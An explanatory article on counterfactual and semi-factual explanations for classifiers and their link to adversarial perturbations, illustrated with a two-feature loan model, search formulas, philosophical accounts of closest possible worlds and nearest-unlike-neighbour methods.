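# Counterfactuals, semi-factuals and adversarial perturbations defined as searches for the nearest or farthest input

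## One formula for three kinds of example

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes. Counterfactuals, semi-factuals and adversarial perturbations are ways of studying how a classifier treats a particular input by comparing it with another. A counterfactual is a similar input that gets a different prediction. A semi-factual is an input that gets the same prediction despite differing from the original, often by a lot. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the original, chosen from all possible changes, that alters the prediction. Counterfactuals and semi-factuals belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people. Adversarial perturbations come from research on how easily models fail.

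Loans are the usual example. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagined a lender who rejects an applicant earning £30,000 a year but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. They tied this to the philosophers' notion of the closest possible world, which here is the one that differs least from the facts while still giving the applicant the loan. Semi-factuals take the form "even if". In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) describe a customer who is refused a $70,000 loan. The counterfactual is that a request for $68,000 would have succeeded. A semi-factual for a customer in the same position is that even a request for $10,000 would have failed, which suggests that the size of the loan was not the main obstacle.

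### Explanation by example

Explanation by example shows a user another case, while other methods show a formula or a ranking of features. Its supporters argue that people already reason this way. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, cite psychological work on how people use examples in everyday argument and user studies in which examples did better than several other formats. *Artificial intelligence explainability* compares this reasoning to case law, where judges reason from precedents. Lay users also seem able to handle the format. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, count similar, typical and counterfactual examples among twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge. They tried out these forms on prototype cards with 32 laypeople.

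An example helps only if the user can work out what it implies for the case at hand. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, describe a house worth $500,000 that is 500 square feet smaller than the one a buyer is asking about and three miles closer to the centre. The buyer can see both differences and still not know their combined effect on the price. In their user studies, people estimated prices more accurately when the examples came with step-by-step adjustments than when they came alone. Although those studies concerned prices rather than classes, a distant example of a class also leaves the user to work out what the differences imply.

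Picking the closest past cases does not solve the problem either. Poché and colleagues note that the model may classify a close case differently, which will confuse a user who is shown that case as support for the decision. A method for choosing examples therefore has to use the prediction as well as the distance.

### A loan model with two features

Take a lender that knows two things about each applicant, income and savings, both on a scale from 0 to 10. An input is then a pair (income, savings). The model computes a score,

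3 · income + 4 · savings − 35,

and approves the loan when the score is at least 0. Write h for the classifier, so that h(x) is its prediction for the input x. The query, written q, is the input whose prediction someone wants explained. Here q = (3, 4). Its score is 9 + 16 − 35 = −10, and the model refuses the loan.

The model learned from a training set of eight past cases. In this example, applicants repay when their income and savings add up to more than 10. This rule determines each applicant's ground-truth label, the class the input actually belongs to, whatever the model predicts.

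| Case | Income | Savings | Score | Prediction | Income + savings | Really repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (query) | 3 | 4 | −10 | refuse | 7 | no |
| A | 1 | 2 | −24 | refuse | 3 | no |
| B | 2 | 6 | −5 | refuse | 8 | no |
| C | 6 | 3 | −5 | refuse | 9 | no |
| D | 9 | 1 | −4 | refuse | 10 | no |
| E | 4 | 5 | −3 | refuse | 9 | no |
| F | 5 | 6 | 4 | approve | 11 | yes |
| G | 7 | 5 | 6 | approve | 12 | yes |
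| H | 3 | 8 | 6 | approve | 11 | yes |

The decision boundary is the surface where the prediction changes between classes. With two features and this score, it is a straight line that runs across the square of possible applicants from (0, 8.75) to (10, 1.25). The line that separates applicants who actually repay from those who default runs from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The two lines cross at (5, 5), and on either side of that point they enclose a thin wedge where the model is wrong. An applicant at (1, 8.5) gets a loan with a score of 2 and then defaults. An applicant at (10, 1) would repay but scores −1. The wedges together cover 6.25% of the square. No training case falls in either wedge, so the model classifies every training case correctly.

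### Distance, argmin and argmax

Words like "similar" and "nearest" need a distance, a function d(q, x) that gives a number for how far apart two inputs are. The simplest choice is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance:

d(q, x) = √((difference in income)² + (difference in savings)²).

The Euclidean distance between q and case A is √(2² + 2²), about 2.83. The Manhattan distance adds the two differences and gives 4. Counting the features that differ gives 2. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, list all three as ways to measure closeness. They add that d is often a metric, which means that it is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never shortens it.

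The choice of distance measure determines which examples count as close. If distance is the number of features changed, the closest examples are sparse, meaning they differ from the query in few features. Euclidean distance doesn't favor sparsity in this way, since changing one feature by 2.83 gives the same distance as changing both by 2. Units matter too. Income and savings share a scale here, so a one-point difference counts equally in either, but a lender that recorded income in pounds and age in years would first have to decide what difference in income should count as much as one year of age.

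Distance can be measured between raw features or between the values a neural network computes from them in its last hidden layer, just before its output. Poché and colleagues describe methods of both kinds and report the criticism that closeness in raw features reflects the data more than the model. Xplique's *API*, the documentation of a software library from the same team, contains a similar warning. The criticism applies less to counterfactuals and semi-factuals, because their condition on predictions depends on the model even when the distance does not. The loan example uses Euclidean distance on the raw features.

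The remaining notation is argmin and argmax, which return the item with the smallest or largest value, rather than the value itself. If three shops are 2, 4 and 7 kilometres away, the minimum distance is 2 kilometres, the argmin is the shop 2 kilometres away, and the argmax is the shop 7 kilometres away.

Several inputs may tie for nearest or farthest. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring model with three yes-or-no features that rejects applicants only if they want both part-time work and a monthly salary of at least $5,000. A rejected applicant has two counterfactuals, each one change away: working full-time or asking for a lower salary. In the paper's method, users can break the tie by ranking the features they would rather change.

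### The two formulas

Poché and colleagues define counterfactuals and semi-factuals by a matched pair of searches. In the notation of the loan example they read:

CF(q) = argmin of d(q, x) over all x in X_cond with h(x) ≠ h(q)

SF(q) = argmax of d(q, x) over all x in X_cond with h(x) = h(q)

The search set, X_cond, contains the inputs the search may choose from. The survey calls it the conditioned input space, and it may depend on the classifier and the query. A counterfactual is the input in this set nearest to the query among those with a different prediction, and a semi-factual is the farthest among those with the same prediction.

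The formulas leave the search set X_cond open, and much of the difference between methods comes from how they choose it. If X_cond is the training set, every candidate is a real past case, and Poché and colleagues call the resulting examples natural. A natural counterfactual is also called a native counterfactual or nearest unlike neighbour. In the loan example, the candidates for the counterfactual are F, G and H, and those for the semi-factual are A to E.

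If X_cond is the whole input space, here every point of the square, the counterfactual formula gives adversarial perturbations, according to Poché and colleagues. (Strictly, it returns the altered input x, and the perturbation is the difference x − q.) *Semantics and explanation* (2020) also equates the counterfactual and adversarial problems, writing both as a search for the closest input that a network puts in another class. The formula is looser than the survey's verbal description, in which an adversarial perturbation makes the model give an incorrect answer with high confidence. The formula requires only a changed prediction and includes neither confidence nor the ground-truth label.

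Some search sets lie between the training set and the whole input space, allowing invented inputs but only realistic ones. An input is plausible if it looks like data that could really occur, and the data manifold is the region of the input space where such data lie. Training cases are plausible by definition, which is the survey's main reason for preferring them. An arbitrary point in the input space may not be plausible, especially when the inputs are images, since most combinations of pixels look like noise.

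The counterfactual formula is more widely accepted than the semi-factual one. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) gives nearly the same definition of a counterfactual and describes it as still very popular in practice. Its version minimises a penalty on the change, which need not be a geometric distance, and fixes in advance the class that the new input must reach. With only two classes, approve and refuse, fixing the class makes no difference. For semi-factuals, Artelt and colleagues find no universally accepted formalisation, and the argmax above is one of several proposals. Alfano and colleagues also maximise distance alone, while Aryal and Keane want a large change in one key feature, little change in the others, and a plausible result.

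Both formulas also require that a nearest or farthest input exists. One does in a finite training set if at least one case meets the condition on predictions, but there may be none in a continuous space. For example, the approved applicant G has no nearest refused input. Inputs on the decision boundary score exactly 0 and are approved, but refused inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so for any refused input there is another slightly nearer to G. Leofante and Potyka therefore define the counterfactual distance as an infimum, the greatest number that no candidate distance falls below, whether or not any candidate attains it. They accept as an approximate counterfactual any input with a different prediction whose distance exceeds the infimum by no more than a chosen tolerance.

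*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) has the same asymmetry. It studies a classifier that gives each point the majority class of its k closest training cases. Ties go to the positive class, so the positive region includes its edge and the negative region does not. The query q is in the negative, or refused, region, so its counterfactual must lie in the positive, or approved, region. Because that region includes its edge, a nearest counterfactual exists.

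A farthest input can also fail to exist simply because features have no upper limit. If income and savings were unlimited, the model would go on approving richer and richer applicants, so an approved applicant would have no farthest approved counterpart. Artelt and colleagues remark that pure maximisation is meaningful only if the features are binary or categorical. In the loan example, the limits of 0 and 10 keep the distances bounded.

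### What a larger search set does to the answer

Suppose a search set S lies inside a larger set T, while the query, the classifier and the distance stay the same.

- Every input in S with a different prediction from q is also in T, so the minimum over T is at most the minimum over S.
- Every input in S with the same prediction as q is also in T, so the maximum over T is at least the maximum over S.

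Enlarging the search set can therefore never raise the minimum or lower the maximum. This holds for any decision boundary and any distance measure, even with an infimum in place of the minimum and a supremum in place of the maximum.

When searching for counterfactuals, the training set lies inside the whole input space, so an adversarial search never returns an input farther from the query than the native counterfactual. Searching a set of plausible inputs that includes the training data gives a distance between these two, or equal to one of them. If the plausible set leaves out some training cases, for example because someone judged them outliers, its nearest counterfactual may be farther away than the native one, but it is still never closer than the adversarial result. For semi-factuals, the search is for the farthest input, so the order is reversed and the training set gives the shortest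 distance.

The rule concerns only distances. The nearest input in the larger set may lie in a different direction from the query and involve a different feature. For example, an applicant whose native counterfactual mostly requires more savings could get one from a wider search that mostly requires more income. A smaller distance also does not make an explanation better, since the extra candidates may be applicants who could not exist. Added requirements shrink the search set, so the nearest remaining candidate is at least as far away as before. A lender might, for instance, refuse to show anyone an example with a lower income than their own.

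## Counterfactuals: the nearest input with a different prediction

Wachter and colleagues first defined a counterfactual explanation in words, as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score p′ if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision. The ideal one, they add, involves the smallest possible change to the values.

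The definition concerns only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a statement about what somebody believes. If a person trusts a stranger because they believe the stranger is a Capricorn, and would lose that trust on learning otherwise, the belief explains the trust whether or not star signs are related to honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual about a loan describes what the model responds to. A lender can produce one without knowing what makes people repay or revealing how the model works inside. This mattered to Wachter and colleagues, who were writing about European data protection law and wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

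### Distance as the goal, prediction as the condition

The most direct way to turn the definition into a calculation is the constrained form:

minimise d(q, x) over all x with h(x) ≠ h(q)

This is the formula CF(q) from the previous section, written as an instruction. Lucic and Haned (2019) define an optimal counterfactual this way in *FOCUS*, a method for models built from many decision trees.

In the loan example, let the search range over every point of the square. The query (3, 4) scores −10, so the new applicant needs 10 more points. Write m for this missing score and w = (3, 4) for the model's two weights. (That w and q happen to be the same pair of numbers is a coincidence.) The length of w, written ‖w‖, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Moving one unit of distance in the direction of w raises the score by 5, and no other direction raises it as fast. Ten points therefore take 2 units of distance.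 The nearest approved point is

q + (m / ‖w‖²) · w = (3, 4) + (10 / 25) · (3, 4) = (4.2, 5.6).

The counterfactual's score is 12.6 + 22.4 − 35 = 0, which is just enough for approval. This step is a projection, which drops a perpendicular from the query to the decision boundary. The explanation for the applicant would be that the model would have approved them with an income of 4.2 and savings of 5.6.

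### Prediction error as a penalty

Few models have a straight boundary, and for most there is no such formula. Wachter and colleagues therefore fold the condition on the prediction into the quantity to be minimised. With f(x) for the model's score, y′ for the score they want, and μ for a weight on the error, their objective is

min over x, max over μ, of μ · (f(x) − y′)² + d(q, x).

If an input misses the target score by any amount, a large enough μ makes the first term arbitrarily large. The total stays finite only for inputs that hit the target exactly, and the solution is the one with the smallest distance. In theory, this is equivalent to the constrained form. In practice, a program picks a value of μ, solves for x, raises μ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. When Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give patients a diabetes risk score of 0.5, they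 reported answers that scored 0.51.

Other versions keep the weight fixed and attach it to the distance. Lucic and Haned do so, as do Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*. A fixed weight turns the condition into a compromise, and the compromise can fail. Suppose the lender looks for the input that minimises

(w · x − 35)² + λ · ‖x − q‖²,

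the squared gap between the score and 0 plus λ times the squared distance. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

(w · x − 35) · w + λ · (x − q) = 0.

The move x − q must therefore be some multiple t of w. At q + t · w the score is −m + t‖w‖². Putting this into the equation gives λt = m − t‖w‖², and so

t = m / (λ + ‖w‖²).

The penalised search thus moves the query by m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²). The direction is the same as for the projection, but the extra λ in the denominator shortens the step.

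| λ | Where the search stops | Score | Distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | (3.6, 4.8) | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | (4, 5.33) | −1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | (4.15, 5.54) | −0.38 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | (4.20, 5.60) | −0.004 | 1.999 |

With λ = 25 the search covers exactly half the distance to approval, and the model still predicts refusal. Smaller weights get closer, but no positive λ reaches approval, because the score always ends λm / (λ + ‖w‖²) short. Close to the target the squared error is almost flat, so removing the last bit of error lowers the loss by less than the extra distance raises it. Leaving the distance unsquared does not help. With λ = 25 the search then covers 1.5 of the 2 units, and from λ = 100 upwards it does not move.

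One remedy is to set the target score past the boundary. With λ = 25, a target of 10 instead of 0 moves the query exactly to (4.2, 5.6). But the same setting is wrong for the other cases. Case E from the training set, which is 3 points short, overshoots to a score of 3.5, and case A, which is 24 points short, stops at −7.

Lucic and Haned use a different error term, which equals the probability that the model gives to the original class until the prediction changes, and zero after that. In a model with two classes, that probability is at least one half until the change, so the total drops suddenly at the boundary. If the weight on the distance is small enough, the nearest input with a new prediction minimises the total. For a query 2 units from the boundary, any weight below 0.25 will do, because the weighted distance to the boundary is then less than one half. But a sudden drop gives an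 optimiser no slope to follow, and neither do decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Lucic and Haned replace each jump with a smooth curve to get a slope, and use the original trees to decide whether the prediction has changed.

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues prefer the constrained form when the model's internals are available, because it can then be solved efficiently for many standard models. The penalised form places fewer requirements on the model, but the classifier must be run on its minimum to check that the prediction changes. A program that skips this check may recommend (3.6, 4.8) to an applicant.

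### No nearest input, or more than one

The point (4.2, 5.6) is approved only because the lender approves scores of at least 0. If the rule were "above 0", the point would be refused and the query would have no nearest approved input, for the same reason that the approved applicant G has no nearest refused one under the original rule. The applicant at (4.203, 5.604) would still get the loan, at a distance of 2.005 from the query, but other approved applicants would be at distances even closer to 2.

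This matters little in practice. With the tolerance that Leofante and Potyka allow, an applicant at distance 2.005 is a good approximate counterfactual. Rounding also solves the problem. If the lender records income and savings in steps of 0.1, the square holds a finite number of applicants, so one of them must be nearest. Under the "above 0" rule, the nearest is (4.1, 5.7), with a score of 0.1 and a distance of about 2.02.

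Ties are more of a nuisance because they affect the advice. A straight boundary and Euclidean distance never produce one, since a circle growing around the query first touches a line at a single point. Suppose the lender also approves anyone whose income is at least 5, whatever the score. The nearest point that qualifies under this new rule is (5, 4), at distance 2, the same distance as (4.2, 5.6). The applicant needs only more income to reach (5, 4), but mostly more savings to reach (4.2, 5.6).

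Exact ties like this are rare with continuous features, but near-ties have much the same effect. Two applicants at (3.1, 4) and (2.9, 4), on either side of q, differ by 0.2 in income but get quite different explanations. The nearest approved point is (5, 4) for the first and about (4.14, 5.65) for the second. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues regard this as a question of fairness, on the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment.

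They also prove that some instability remains even with a single straight boundary. If random noise with variance 1 shifts every feature of the query, the expected squared distance between the old and new counterfactuals is d − 1, where d is the number of features, because the projection removes only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. For a small image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this is 783, slightly less than the expected squared distance of 784 that the noise moves the query itself. A near-tie is more serious because a tiny shift in the query can produce a large shift in the counterfactual.

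A search on a neural network can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than the points around it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points, take the best result as the counterfactual, and suggest offering the others as a varied set of explanations. The others may require larger changes, but they may be more useful to an applicant who cannot make the smallest one.

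### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers ran into both difficulties decades earlier, when they tried to explain what makes an ordinary "if it had been" sentence true. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) proposed that "if A, then B" is true if B is true in a possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual world. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. In the formal version, a selection function takes A and the actual world and returns a single world, so the theory does not allow ties, a restriction known as the uniqueness assumption.

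Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, which reprints his 1973 essay on the subject, calls the assumption that there is never more than one closest world thoroughly implausible. His example is the supposition that the composers Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. They could both be French or both be Italian, and the two worlds may be equally close to the actual one. Lewis's first repair is to require that the consequent, B, hold in every closest world. It is then false that the two would have been French and false that they would have been Italian, but true that they would have been one or the other.

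The loan with two rules has the same structure. Its closest approved applicants are (4.2, 5.6) and (5, 4). On Lewis's test, "if the model had approved, income would have been higher" is true because it holds at both points, while "if the model had approved, savings would have been higher" is false because it fails at the second. A program that returns the first nearest point it finds behaves like Stalnaker's selection function, with the starting point of the search breaking the tie. Lewis (1981) later argued in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* that the dispute is smaller than it seems. Stalnaker treats a tie as a choice that language and context have left open, and a sentence passes Lewis's test exactly when it passes Stalnaker's under every way of breaking the ties. This suggests that a cautious explanation should report either all the nearest inputs or only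 what they have in common.

Lewis also objected to the assumption that there is at least one closest world, which he named the limit assumption. In any world where he is over 7 feet tall, he exceeds 7 feet by some amount, and in a closer world he exceeds it by half as much, so no world is closest. Anything then holds in "every closest world", and it becomes true that if he were over 7 feet tall, he would bump his head on the sky. "Over 7 feet" and "above 0" both lack a closest case because each excludes its own boundary. Kaufmann (2017), in *The Limit Assumption*, observes that writers on conditionals routinely invoke the assumption because it allows a simpler definition. Writing a counterfactual as an argmin also simplifies the definition by assuming that a closest input exists.

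Lewis's own solution doesn't require a closest world. Roughly, the sentence is true if, within some degree of closeness, there are A-worlds and B holds at all of them. This gives sensible results for the "above 0" rule. Every approved applicant within 2.2 of q has savings above 5, so it is true that savings would have been above 5, but not that they would have been exactly 5.6. Lewis also considers coarse-graining, or ignoring most of the fine differences between worlds so that the case resembles a finite one. He left open whether this could work for ordinary language, but it plainly can for a lender that already rounds its figures.

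Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces the method of Wachter and colleagues to Lewis and Stalnaker through the idea of the closest possible world. The parallel with the uniqueness and limit assumptions goes beyond that lineage and is based on comparing the formulas. The parallel is limited because the philosophers' test and the search run in opposite directions. Stalnaker and Lewis start from a supposition, find the closest world where it holds, and check the outcome, whereas a counterfactual search starts from a different prediction and finds the features that go with it. The explanation given to the applicant puts the features first again: with an income of 4.2 and savings of 5.6, the model would have approved.

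This last sentence fixes every feature, so its truth does not depend on closeness. It is just as true that the model would have approved an income of 9 and savings of 9. Closeness only determines which of the many true sentences the applicant is given. If no input is nearest, or several tie, the explanation is not false, but the claim that it describes *the* smallest change is undermined. The answer may also be too precise. Hajek (2025) objects that accounts based on similarity make implausibly specific counterfactuals true. Under the original loan rule, for example, they make it true that if the model had approved, income would have been exactly 4.2.

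The philosophers were less definite about what closeness is. Stalnaker left the criteria for ordering worlds to pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Lewis thought that people weigh respects of similarity by their importance, and that the weights shift with the conversation. He also denied that one fact can change alone. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions or the orders in his camp would have had to be different too. The definition of Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, keeps all the other variables constant. They admit that this treats the features as independent, but give two reasons to accept it. One use of a counterfactual is to find errors in the data, and one entry can be wrong without another being wrong. An accurate model of what causes what is also very hard to build and to explain to the public. The first reason works for checking a form,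 but it is weaker for an applicant planning what to do next, since a rise in income usually affects savings.

### How the distance decides the answer

A computer search can't leave closeness to context, so someone has to choose a distance. In the loan example, replacing the Euclidean distance with the Manhattan distance changes the advice. Manhattan distance adds the changes in income and savings, counting a point of each equally. A point of savings raises the score by 4 and a point of income by only 3, so the shortest way to reach approval is to raise savings alone. The nearest approved applicant is (3, 6.5), who has the query's income and 2.5 more in savings. The earlier answer, (4.2, 5.6), is 2.8 away by this measure.

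Lucic and Haned treat the choice of distance as a way to serve different users. They offer several distances, including cosine distance, which depends only on the proportions between features. Cosine distance is a poor fit for the loan example. The points (4.2, 5.6) and (6, 8) both have the same ratio of income to savings as q, so both are at cosine distance zero from q and count as "nearest", although (6, 8) requires far more money.

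Scale is the other half of the choice. Wachter and colleagues recommend a Manhattan distance that divides each difference by a measure of how much the feature normally varies, its median absolute deviation or MAD:

d(q, x) = sum over features k of |q_k − x_k| / MAD_k

A feature's MAD is the median gap between its values and their median. The savings of the eight training cases have a median of 5, and the gaps are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the MAD is 1.5. The MAD for income is 2. A one-point change therefore adds 1/2 to the distance if it is in income and 1/1.5 if it is in savings. The same change adds less to the distance in features that vary more among real applicants. Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD to the more common standard deviation because a few extreme cases barely affect it. They choose the Manhattan form because it favours sparse explanations, which mention only one or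 two features and are easier to follow.

They tested the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. The question was what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. For one white student with a below-average prediction, three distances gave these answers:

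| Distance | Grade-point average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (original values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared Euclidean, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Manhattan, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade-point averages normally stop at about 4, so the first answer is impossible. The unscaled distance produced it because grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of 5.7 in the grade counted as small. With the same network and student, scaling removed the problem, and the Manhattan form left the grade unchanged.

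The search also at first returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data code as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, once with race fixed at each permitted value, and kept the closer result. For the two Black students in their example, whose predictions were below average, the counterfactual changed their race to white under all three distances. They take this as evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because a change to other variables may have been smaller.

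The recommended distance does not always give a unique counterfactual or favor a sparse one. With a linear model and a scaled Manhattan distance, the feature that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance when changed alone is the one with the largest product of weight and MAD. In the loan example, this product is 3 × 2 = 6 for income and 4 × 1.5 = 6 for savings. Because the products are equal, every point on the boundary from (3, 6.5) to (6⅓, 4) is equally near, including the sparse answers at the two ends and the mixtures between them.

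If a ninth applicant, at (10, 5), is added to the data and the model stays the same, the MAD of income stays at 2 and that of savings falls to 1. This breaks the tie, and the only counterfactual is now (6⅓, 4), which changes income alone. An applicant could therefore receive different advice about the same decision by the same model because another person was added to the data. The formula also fails whenever more than half of the cases share one value, as they often do for a yes-or-no feature, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. Wachter and colleagues present their distance as a sensible first choice that each application should refine.

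### Any other class, or a chosen one

The condition h(x) ≠ h(q) allows any prediction other than the current one. Lucic and Haned use this condition, while Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues fix a class y′ in advance and require h(x) = y′.

The two conditions can differ only when there are more than two classes. Suppose the lender refuses scores below −5, approves scores of at least 0, and sends everything in between to a loan officer. The nearest applicant with any other prediction is now (3.6, 4.8), at distance 1, whose application goes to the loan officer. The nearest applicant in the chosen class, approval, is still (4.2, 5.6), at distance 2. In general, the search for any other class returns the nearest of all the chosen-class counterfactuals, so fixing a class never reduces the distance. A classifier of handwritten digits has nine chosen-class counterfactuals for each image, one for every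 digit it did not predict, provided it can output each of those digits.

Wachter and colleagues look for an input with a particular score, which can be an even stricter requirement. Asking for a score of exactly 5 gives (4.8, 6.4), 3 units from the query, even though the model would approve the applicant after a move of 2 units. A lender might want this margin so that the advice still holds if the model changes slightly, but the result is then no longer the smallest change that gets the loan.

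The right condition depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know which other class the model is closest to predicting should allow any other class. For a loan applicant, the search should require approval, since the nearest different prediction may be of no use to them.

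## Searching only the training set: nearest unlike neighbours

The applicant at (3, 4) has learned that the model would approve an income of 4.2 with savings of 5.6. Perhaps nobody with those figures has ever applied. The lender can avoid this problem by offering a native counterfactual, which means using its own training set as the search set X_cond. Of the three approved cases, F, with an income of 5 and savings of 6, is the nearest at a distance of 2.83. The unrestricted search reached approval at a distance of 2, so the real case is about 41% farther away. Other distances rank the three cases differently:

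| Case | Euclidean | Manhattan | Manhattan scaled by MAD | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (5, 6) | 2.83 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| G (7, 5) | 4.12 | 5 | 2.67 | 2 |
| H (3, 8) | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Nearest of all inputs | 2 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |

Under Manhattan distance, F and H tie for nearest. H has the query's income and 4 more in savings, so it is the only candidate that differs from the query in only one feature. A lender who wants a sparse explanation should therefore choose H. Under the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, F alone is nearest.

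### From confidence measure to explanation

The older name, nearest unlike neighbour, comes from work on classifiers that give a new input the class of the training cases closest to it. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used the idea to measure confidence in such a classifier's decisions. The user sets a threshold for this measure to determine which decisions are acceptable. If a training case from another class is close to the input, the input is probably near the edge of its own class, so its classification deserves less trust.

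Researchers in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving and adapting past cases, also studied unlike neighbours, but rarely as explanations. Poché and colleagues report that unlike neighbours were first used in explanation only to find semi-factuals. They know of one method, KLEOR, that showed users the unlike neighbour itself, as a "nearest miss" beside a semi-factual. They seem to have overlooked *The What-If Tool* (2019), which describes an interactive program for examining models. For any data point the user selects, it finds the most similar one with a different prediction.

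The program needs a distance that handles both categories and numbers. If two people differ in a categorical feature, such as employment status, their distance on that feature is the probability that two random people in the data share a value for it. When 90% of applicants have a job and 10% do not, this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With an even split, it is 0.5. A difference therefore counts for more in a feature where most people have the same value.

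### What the restriction guarantees

The training set is finite, so the search can check every case and cannot get stuck in a local minimum. It needs one distance per case and the model's predictions, which the lender can store in advance, but no access to the model's internals. It fails only if the model gives every training case the same prediction as the query. If the lender's records held only A to E, there would be no native counterfactual for q, although the point (4.2, 5.6) would still exist.

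Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, measured these advantages on 40 datasets, with a neural network and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) for each. Their plain nearest-neighbour search found a counterfactual for every query, in an average of 4 milliseconds for the neural networks and 62 for the forests. Apart from the What-If Tool's search, which is almost the same, no rival method found one for more than 78% of queries on average. The slowest rival took over two minutes per query for the networks and over half an hour for the forests, though they note that it would run faster with access to the models' gradients.

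Real cases are also more likely to remain valid counterfactuals when the model changes, because they rarely lie exactly on the boundary. F has a score of 4, so if the lender raised the pass mark by 3 points, F would still get the loan but (4.2, 5.6) would not. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* by retraining models on the German Credit dataset after removing a single case. Of the native counterfactuals, 92.5% still got the target prediction, against about 73% for two methods that search all inputs.

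The advantage was much smaller when the model changed more. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, they trained one model on half of the training data and the next on the other half. Only 35% to 39% of native counterfactuals survived, depending on how distance was measured, against 16% to 33% for the unrestricted methods. Dutta and colleagues therefore add a condition. They sample the model's output at random points around each training case, subtract the standard deviation from the mean, and accept the case only if the result passes a threshold. Nearly all of the accepted cases survived, but they were about twice as far from the query. A simpler version of this condition in the loan example is to accept only cases with a score of at least 5. The lender must then pass over F and offer H, at distance 4.

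A real case is also somebody's record, so a lender who shows an applicant F reveals another customer's income and savings. The lender then loses what Brughmans and colleagues count as one of the benefits of counterfactuals, being able to explain a decision without disclosing private data.

### Few real cases differ in only one or two features

A more general drawback is that the nearest real case may differ from the query in many features. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two features. They base this limit on evidence that people learning unfamiliar categories find single-feature changes easier, but acknowledge that the limit needs more testing with users.

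One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The query is an 80 kg man who has had 6 units on an empty stomach in one hour, and the model predicts "over". A good counterfactual is the same man after an hour and a half, when he is under the limit. A bad one is an 80 kg woman who has had 6.5 units with a full meal over three hours. She is also under the limit, but four features differ, so the user can't tell which of them matter.

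To find out how common good counterfactuals are, Keane and Smyth took 20 public datasets, compared each case with the cases in other classes, and counted the features on which they differed. Five of the datasets gave these shares of pairs:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | 1 or 2 differences | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 1.5% | 23% | 3% | 72% |
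| German credit | 914 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.3% | 8.8% | 91% | – |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 94.9% |

In 17 of the 20 datasets, the share with one or two differences rounds to zero. Blood alcohol has the highest share.

These figures overstate the shortage for a user, who needs only one good counterfactual. In the loan data, two of the 15 pairs of a refused and an approved case, B with F and E with G, differ in a single feature. That is 13% of the pairs, but B and E make up 40% of the refused cases. Exact matching also exaggerates the shortage, because it treats incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 as different. When Keane and Smyth treated values within 1% or 2% of each other as equal, about 11% of cases in five datasets had a good counterfactual, which is still few but far more than the table suggests.

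Even when a sparse counterfactual exists, a search by distance may not return it. B's single-feature partner is F, at distance 3, but its nearest approved case is H, at 2.24. E's single-feature partner is G, at distance 3, but its nearest approved case is F, at 1.41. Each of these nearest unlike neighbours differs from the original case in two features.

### Adapting real cases

Keane and Smyth's remedy is to reuse the few good pairs for queries that have none. Their method works as follows:

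1. Collect all pairs of training cases that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features.
2. Find the pair with a member most similar to the query.
3. Build a new input from the query, but replace the features on which the pair differs with the values of the pair's other member.
4. Run the model on the new input. If the prediction changes, return it.
5. If not, try the values that other nearby cases of the desired class have for those features, until the prediction changes or the cases run out.

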